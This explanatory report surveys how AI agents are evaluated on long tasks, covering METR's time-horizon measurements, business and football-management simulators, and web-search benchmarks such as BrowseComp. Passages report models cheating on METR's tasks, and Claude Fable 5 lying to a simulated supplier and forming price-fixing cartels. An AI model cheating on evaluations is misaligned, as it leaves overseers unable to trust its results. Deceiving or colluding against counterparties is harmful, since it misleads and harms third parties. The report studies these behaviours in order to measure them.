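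METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also updated 53 tasks. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks on which agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software, but a comparison of the two systems showed relatively little effect on the horizons.

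| Period of the trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changes, partly because both trends use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Among models released from 2023 onward, the new suite lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models were the same, so part of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR included. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

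| Model | 50% horizon, January 2026 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

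METR produces the intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts, then refitting the curve. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 overlap too much to tell from the table which model has the longer horizon. A METR author accepts this and says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The uncertainty matters less for the long-run trend. Opus 4.5's horizon is about 90 times that of the first GPT-4, so the increase would still be large if the estimate at either end were off by a factor of two.

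On March 3, 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that its curve-fitting software had included by mistake. The penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and for strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models in the table are somewhat high. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

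### How much depends on the curve

METR's own analysis of the correction showed that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When the researcher changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, though it should have stayed the same or risen.

This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit the data much worse. The fitting procedure then produces a shallower curve, which can raise the headline 50% time horizon while lowering the 80% horizon. When the failures were removed, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

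METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. Some assumed a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, some used curves with a different shape, and others smoothed the observed success rates. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%, mostly staying within the published intervals. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting used the same slope for every model. It implies a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours for Opus 4.6. That seems a better single estimate than 12 hours, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about which tasks to include.

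Nguyen and Fithian changed a different assumption, that every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. They replaced this part of METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

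Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models predicted held-out results better than METR's same-slope version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from language models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, so the finding affects the chart's early years more than its latest points. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result almost matched METR's original chart. The chart may therefore show models' relative ability more reliably than it shows their horizons in hours.

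### How long the tasks take people

Errors in the human times would affect the horizon even if the curve were perfect. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of estimates made without timing anyone fall within a factor of four. These random errors don't simply cancel out, because the longest times in a noisy list tend to be overestimates. The longest tasks in the suite are therefore probably shorter than their labels. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

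Ignoring failures has the opposite effect. Suppose two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six. METR records a length of two hours, although the task was evidently harder than that for half of those who tried. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The two corrections are similar in size but opposite in direction, so neither is a good reason to move the estimate for Opus 4.6 far in one direction.

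The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human time estimates. It changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, even though a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same.

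An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR's times were right for short tasks but double the true figure for tasks longer than eight hours, the latest models would appear to have gained an extra doubling in time horizon, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. METR can't easily rule this out, because it timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to test it.

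The people METR hires also start without any knowledge of the project. A fault that takes them two hours to fix might take 20 minutes for an employee who knows the code. METR acknowledges this, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in that time. It uses newcomers to make the comparison fair, since the agent doesn't know the project either. That is sensible, but it would give an employer choosing between an agent and an experienced employee too favourable a picture of the agent.

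### Running out of long tasks

The original calculation used tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once models could do most of these, a handful of long tasks strongly influenced the result. Without METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from removing the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

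Contamination could explain such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in its standard harness. R&D World reports that METR's usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them removed the data for several long tasks and gave 71 hours, with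 an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR concluded that none of the three estimates was a robust measurement.

METR needed harder tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Four attempts at a 30-hour task would take 120 hours of expert work, even if everyone succeeded. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and most of the human times are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

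The new result is close to what the earlier trend would suggest. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. That rate is equivalent to a tenfold increase each year. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued that horizons were growing at about that speed and would probably slow down in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning came to use a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

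METR originally extrapolated that the horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A doubling time of 3.6 months, starting from 40 hours in September 2026, would bring that forward to about April 2027. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks needn't follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty. If difficulty for models levels off again somewhere above 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in ability. If difficulty rises unusually steeply instead, horizons would grow little even with a large improvement in ability.

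MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, sets long tasks in which an agent must write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one. The agent can run the existing program but can't read its source code. Because the original program supplies the correct outputs, the benchmark's developers can set a very large task without writing a detailed answer key. They still need to estimate how long a person would take, since few people would pay several engineers to rebuild the same large program. Contamination is also a risk if the original program's code is public. The agent also always has a working example to check its program against, which is a much clearer specification than most software projects start with.

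### Tidy tasks and messy work

The tasks in METR's public suite are self-contained, and a program can check whether an agent has succeeded. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR's later work found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Training may widen this gap. A METR author notes that developers can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning, so models get extensive practice at work that resembles a benchmark. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies use for training, and those companies have far more money. METR also tends to choose tasks it thinks models will be able to do within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest.

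A model's horizon can differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models misread the screen. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on such tasks. Horizons in several fields have grown at similar rates, so the growth rate in one field is a better guide to other fields than the horizon itself.

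The November update also includes tasks that test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR nevertheless rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend, and METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

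Naam (2026), an author and investor, estimates the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data OpenAI and Google have published on how their models handle work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the models' time horizons on this work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and six hours for Google (41 times longer).

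Naam's comparison infers those longer figures from the models' scores on a combined index of many benchmarks; METR didn't measure them directly. Impossible requests also affect the 80% level. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible or hopelessly vague, even a perfect agent could barely reach 80% at any task length. A comparison at 50% would be less affected, and having experts attempt a sample of the failed requests would show how many were possible. Still, OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, so the gap is real even if 33 and 41 overstate it.

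## Long simulated runs and what length adds

METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a person. Other benchmark developers call tasks "long" for different reasons, and a task can be long in one sense and short in another. The word has four common meanings:

- Human time is how long the work takes an expert.
- Number of steps is how many actions the task needs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, count the fewest that would complete it, so finding and buying headphones on a website takes eight steps even if an agent fumbles through fifty.
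- Tokens or running time measure how much an agent uses during an attempt.
- Delay is the time between an action and its consequence, as when a price rise drives customers away two months later.

In *FM-Bench*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had six people play a football-management game that covers 20 simulated years. Two reached the end, one in four hours and the other in ten. The game involves very long simulated delays, but it takes people less time than many of METR's tasks.

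### Simulated businesses and football clubs

Most benchmarks give an agent quick feedback, such as an error message when a command fails. A simulator can put simulated months between a decision and its result, yet run through them in hours. It can also score the whole run with a number it calculates itself, such as the cash left at the end.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine. Each task is simple, but agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delays. A model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance,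 $11,182. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, but only for a machine without these competitors. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that similar tests now cover online shops and a supermarket.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is its final cash. Advertising and research cost money immediately, but subscriptions, better products and damage to the company's reputation come later. The agent never sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support records and social media. Meanwhile, competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

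Sixteen models each played three times, and only three models ended any run with more than $1 million. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulator's chance events, so much of the variation came from the agents' decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

In FM-Bench, an agent manages a club against 15 rivals, with 340 to 400 decision points over 20 simulated years. Youth players and new facilities take years to pay off, and nobody can see a player's true ability. The score combines league finishes, squad value and growth in the club's value. Fifteen models each played three runs with different seeds, and every run reached the end.

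| Player | CEO-Bench, best final cash | CEO-Bench, bankruptcies | FM-Bench, mean score and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 90.9 ± 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | 86.4 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 75.0 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | 80.7 ± 10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $60,000 | 2 of 3 | 36.9 ± 22.7 |
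| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 | 88.5 ± 0.2 |
| Simple script | $15.8 million | not given | 17.1 ± 12.3 |

The scripts in the last row follow fixed rules and use no language model. The script beat every model on CEO-Bench but lost to every model on FM-Bench, perhaps because of how the researchers chose the scripts. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu searched through many versions of the CEO-Bench script and kept the best, whereas the models had to learn the market as they went. The FM-Bench script is a single hand-written strategy. Another FM-Bench script, which could read the hidden information, averaged 95.5, not far above Claude Fable 5.

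Three runs are too few to separate the leaders. The statistical error on Claude Fable 5's FM-Bench average is about three points, more than its lead over Kimi K2.6. Models are also inconsistent on long research tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) gave seven models 36 AI research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest and weakest models were 0.24 apart on the average of three runs, but only 0.12 apart on the best of three. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but less reliably than the stronger ones.

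A shorter football game would have ranked the models differently. On one seed, the ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking, rising to 0.78 by year 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five and ten years but finished 12th. Across all seeds, the higher-scoring models tended to cut back on slow investments as the end approached (a correlation of −0.58 between late investment and score) and to leave less cash idle (−0.50). Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should spend its idle cash on players, then finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. Both correlations with score are imprecise with only 15 models, but they concern choices that a short test can't measure.

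CEO-Bench's harness clears the agent's history every simulated week, and FM-Bench's does so at every decision point, so neither simulator requires a model to read the history of a whole run at once. The agent relies instead on its own notes and on records it can look up. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes a long task from a long context (how much text a model can take in at once) and from long-term memory (what the system keeps between steps or sessions). These simulators test long tasks and note-keeping, but provide little evidence about how models handle long contexts.

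### Credit for unfinished work

Long technical tasks are usually graded pass or fail, which reveals little when most agents fail. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each of its 46 command-line tasks into parts and gives marks for each part. An attempt's reward is the weighted average of its marks, from 0 to 1. Hidden tests carry most of the marks, so an agent can't score well by satisfying only the checks it can see.

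The 17 models used an average of 9.8 million tokens and 239 episodes per task, where an episode is one round of reading the terminal and issuing commands. Grok 4.5 did best, with a reward of at least 0.95 on 28.3% of the tasks and full marks on 19.6%. Ten models didn't get full marks on any task, but their average rewards still differed. Across all models, 63% of attempts earned a reward between 0.05 and 0.95, and a pass-or-fail grader would have recorded them as failures.

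Partial credit is useful for comparing agents that rarely finish but, like a mean rubric score, it doesn't show whether anyone could use the work. The scores also partly measure speed, because 79% of the failed attempts the researchers classified hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. But most of those were far from complete, with average rewards of 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model, so a few more minutes probably wouldn't have been enough. In 14 other attempts, the agent earned a reward of at least 0.75 and then stopped early, apparently treating the task as complete.

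### A constant chance of failure

A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to fail. In the simplest model, every step has the same chance of success, p, failures are independent, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps 36.6% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes them 90.5% of the time, so a small gain in reliability per step can look like a large gain in the ability to do long tasks.

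In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human time instead of steps. In his analysis, a model's 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life, with each further stretch of that length halving the chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of almost four hours.

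The risk of failure per minute can't be the same for all tasks and at every point in a task, because the measured 80% horizons are shorter than that would imply. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was about a tenth.

The risk may fall as an agent gets further into a task, which is how Ord later interpreted the data in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But differences between tasks can produce the same curve. If half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, with a constant risk within each task, the combined 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that if the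 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a risk that stays constant, falls or even rises during each task.

Repeated attempts in METR's data show that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, though a falling risk of failure may also play a part.

Zhao also tested whether a step becomes harder when it belongs to a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next calculation. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. In a later experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more answers made little difference. With a second small model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when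 the chain doubled to 96. Length can make individual steps harder, at least for small models on artificial tasks.

### Comparing a long task with its parts

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this effect on realistic tasks. A developer divides a task into stages that a grader can check, such as finding a bug, changing the data model and passing the final tests. The same agent, in the same harness, attempts each stage with the earlier stages already complete. Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the expected rate for the whole task. The agent also attempts the whole task without interruption, which gives the observed rate. The "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the expected rate divided by the observed rate.

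For example, an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it does so only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. A residual of zero means the short stages fully predict the long task. A negative residual means the agent does better than expected, perhaps because it can correct earlier mistakes in the full run.

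Peng and colleagues ran no experiments, and none of the studies they reviewed makes the whole comparison. The closest is ChainSWE, which has 100 chains of software bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. On SWE-Milestone, another benchmark, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of software projects, but the best score for continuous work was 38%.

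Independent failures can't explain the drop from 58.9% to 36.5% in ChainSWE, because the study scores each bug separately and such failures would leave the average unchanged. But the drop doesn't show that the length of the run caused it, since an agent's bad repair may have left worse code for the next one. The 36.5% also includes bugs that agents attempted after an earlier repair had failed, whereas the residual includes a stage only when all earlier stages have succeeded.

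The evidence therefore doesn't establish that long benchmarks measure a separate ability. The case would be stronger if agents with equal success on the short stages had consistently different residuals across many long tasks. Even then, the residuals would show only where there is a gap. Finding its cause would take experiments, such as clearing the agent's history or repairing its code halfway through a run to see whether the gap shrinks.

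The residual also depends on how the developer divides the task. A stage's starting point may reveal where a bug is, which makes the stage easier than it would be in the full run. Two reasonable divisions could give residuals with opposite signs, in which case Peng and colleagues would draw no conclusion.

Wang, Bai and colleagues reach a bolder conclusion without making this comparison. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining independent tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 attempts at website, operating-system, database and simulated-robot tasks. Success on the operating-system and database tasks held up over the first few extensions and then collapsed, while success on the website and simulated-robot tasks fell steeply almost at once. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to planning errors and forgetting, and argue that better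 base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

A delayed collapse doesn't fit a constant failure rate, under which success falls fastest at the start. But the added steps may also have been harder. Where the researchers joined independent tasks, they could have checked whether the success rate on the combined task was lower than the product of the separate rates. The diagnosis of planning errors and forgetting comes from a model judge that read the failed attempts. Its labels closely matched a human's on 40 of them, which suggests that the labels are consistent but doesn't prove that the labelled mistakes caused the failures. The main results cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, so they are weak evidence about what better models can do.

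CEO-Bench checks the effect of length more crudely, by cutting the simulation from 500 days to 50. In the shorter run, none of the models tested finished with more cash than it started with, so their difficulties may not come from length alone. However, 50 days may be too short for a company with no customers to earn back what it spends. The result would be stronger evidence if a script were shown to make a profit in that time.

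### From simulators to real management

A good simulator score shows that an agent can keep a complicated operation going under that simulator's rules. It is weaker evidence of management ability in general. Eleven models played both CEO-Bench and FM-Bench, and their two rankings have a correlation of only 0.18, though some of the disagreement must be chance. Kimi K2.6 came second of 15 at football management in FM-Bench but lost more than 95% of its company's cash in CEO-Bench.

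Comparisons with people are limited too. Four of the six people who tried FM-Bench permanently lost their jobs in the simulation, and the best scored 74.6, about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six were playing for the first time, so their results are weak evidence of how the models compare with experienced managers.

Real customers and suppliers can also behave in ways that a simulator's designers didn't anticipate. Futurism describes a trial in which an AI agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices with $1,000. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. About half a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 beat its rivals on Vending-Bench 2. The newer model may be better, but its success in the simulator doesn't show that it would have avoided those purchases. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench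 and may reward promises that a real supplier would ignore. For that reason, their own benchmark, CEO-Bench, uses fixed rules for almost everything.

A score based on cash can also reward conduct that no company should want. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Price-fixing can raise an agent's balance in a simulator but could lead to prosecution in a real market.

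## Web search by agents

In most tests of web search, the agent sends queries to a real search engine and opens real pages, so the test's designers can't control everything it sees as they could in a simulator. The pages change from day to day and may contain the test's answers. A correct answer can come from skilful searching, but also from a good search engine, something the model learned in training or a leaked copy of the test. Researchers have tried to separate these causes mainly by modifying one benchmark, BrowseComp.

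### Questions written backwards

OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, in 2025. *LakeQA* (2026) explains that the question writers started from a known fact, which became the answer, and added conditions until no other answer fitted. One example in *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom has a doctorate.

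Anyone who has the title can check it quickly by opening the publication and looking up its authors. Finding the title is much harder because each condition alone fits many publications. Suppose that, of 100,000 publications about food, one in 50 covers all three themes, one in 50 has an author who taught in West Bengal and one in 40 meets the remaining conditions. If these conditions are independent, only one publication should meet them all. An agent that searches by theme alone would have 2,000 candidates.

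The writers also checked that their questions were difficult. A question qualified only if up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer and leading models of the time, including OpenAI's own deep research agent, failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. A writer can be sure that the intended answer fits but can't check the whole web for a second one, so an agent that found a different answer meeting every condition would be marked wrong.

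Requiring short answers makes grading easy but excludes much of what people ask search agents to do. Someone who wants a report on the evidence for a new drug needs the agent to choose which studies to trust and explain where they conflict. BrowseComp's grader compares only the final answer with the key, so an agent that found the answer on the authors' own pages gets the same mark as one that found it in a dubious forum post. Agents also get no credit for noticing that a request is ambiguous, because the question writers tried to remove all ambiguity.

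Other benchmarks cover some of this. GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, tests the use of tools more broadly, so search is only one of the skills involved. DeepSearchQA has 900 tasks in 17 fields, and its answers are complete lists. The agent has to judge when its list is finished, whereas on BrowseComp it can stop once a candidate meets every condition. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the agent found):

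F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct list has ten items and an agent gives twelve, nine of them correct, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is about 82%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored 91.3% as a single agent in February 2026.

### Scores near the ceiling

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model state of the art at browsing. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4%, according to OpenAI results reported by the software company Vellum. The gap is about 14 questions and could easily be due to chance. In June, R&D World had listed Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, using Anthropic's figures. A team can use more compute, so the 93.3% doesn't show that Mythos 5 searches better than GPT-6 Astra. With scores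 this high, BrowseComp is close to saturation.

Agents still struggle with other kinds of web search. *HyperBrowseComp* (October 2026) has 423 questions in 13 languages, and the evidence may be in a video, a map or a scanned document. The researchers ran models without internet access to check that the questions tested search rather than recall. The best system scored 31.68%. On 57.68% of the questions, none of the five models tested with built-in search answered correctly.

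### Changing only the search engine

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. To build it, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. The researchers also added about 76 distracting documents per question, which they found by searching for parts of the question.

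BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. It drops 124 because o3 gave no usable evidence, 137 because a page couldn't be downloaded, and 175 because the question or its evidence failed checks by students. Most of the 436 dropped questions probably have sound answers. GPT-6 Astra missed only about 108 questions on the full BrowseComp, so it matched the answer key on at least 328 of the 436, though it may have learned some of those answers in training.

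In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent searches with a retriever, a program that picks documents from the collection in response to a query. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a long-established retriever that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. They also tested the models closed-book, without a retriever.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
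| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

Replacing BM25 with a better retriever, and changing nothing else, raised GPT-5's score by 14 points with slightly fewer searches and more than doubled Claude Opus 4's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Opus 4 with BM25 but trailed it by seven points with the better retriever. A company that tests its model with its own search engine is therefore measuring both, and a rival's lower score may come from a weaker search engine.

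GPT-4.1's results show that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right documents. It scored 14.6% with BM25 and 35.4% with the better retriever, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the supporting documents.

The closed-book results also give a minimum for how much search contributed. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without search and 70.1% with it. Even if it got all of the first group right again, it must have used search to answer at least 59% of the others: (70.1 − 26.2)/(100 − 26.2). The same calculation gives at least 35% for Claude Opus 4. Recall alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's lead over Opus 4. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5 and o3 on BrowseComp, because the other models could answer so few questions without search.

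The fixed collection also lets researchers see whether a failed agent missed the evidence or found it and reasoned badly, because Chen and colleagues labelled the documents that support each answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses BrowseComp-Plus for this reason. It relies on a single model judge to decide whether final answers are correct, but its measures of what agents found don't depend on the judge.

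### Searching or confirming?

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examined whether agents discover answers by searching or mostly confirm what they already suspect. It first tested models without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4). Across six models and four benchmarks, including GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, pass@4 without tools averaged 38.9%.

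The researchers say that a model could reach such scores through broad knowledge, without seeing the test, but this explanation fits MiniMax M2.5 poorly. It is the smallest of the open models they tested, with 230 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), yet its closed-book score on BrowseComp was about twice that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. Exposure to BrowseComp's questions or to similar training material would explain this more easily.

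In the second experiment, the researchers removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let the models search what was left. All six models did worse than with no search at all, although they could in principle have ignored the useless results and answered from memory. Average pass@4 fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and lose their way when they find no confirmation. But the instructions also differed between the two tests. In the closed-book test, the researchers told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default instructions in the search test called for a rigorous investigation with cross-checked sources. A model that found no support may have held back a guess it would have offered in the closed-book test. Because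 pass@4 gives full credit for one correct answer in four attempts, this could account for part of the fall in pass@4. Repeating the search test with the instruction to guess would show how much.

The third experiment traced where each query came from. More than half contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a document it had retrieved. Depending on the model, agents also used only 25% to 32% of the supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it. The second result is more worrying because ignoring a document that supports the answer is a mistake, whereas a person who had run out of leads would also try a new idea of their own.

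### New questions about recent facts

The researchers wrote 335 questions to test models on things they couldn't already know. Each question depends on at least one fact from the previous 90 days, taken from sources such as film, sports, earthquake and software-security databases. They excluded famous events because developers might add these to a model soon after they happen. In one question, a software flaw disclosed in 2026 provides the clues to an older flaw in an email-marketing tool, and the agent must give the year of the older flaw. That flaw is years old, but an agent can't identify the tool without first finding the new one.

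The question writers trained on BrowseComp questions to aim for the same difficulty. Three other people then attempted each new question, and the researchers dropped it if any of the three solved it within 30 minutes. Reviewers also checked that older pages could not replace the recent evidence.

Without search, all 11 models scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, they scored much lower on these questions than on BrowseComp. The table shows nine of the models, with scores averaged over four attempts.

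| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
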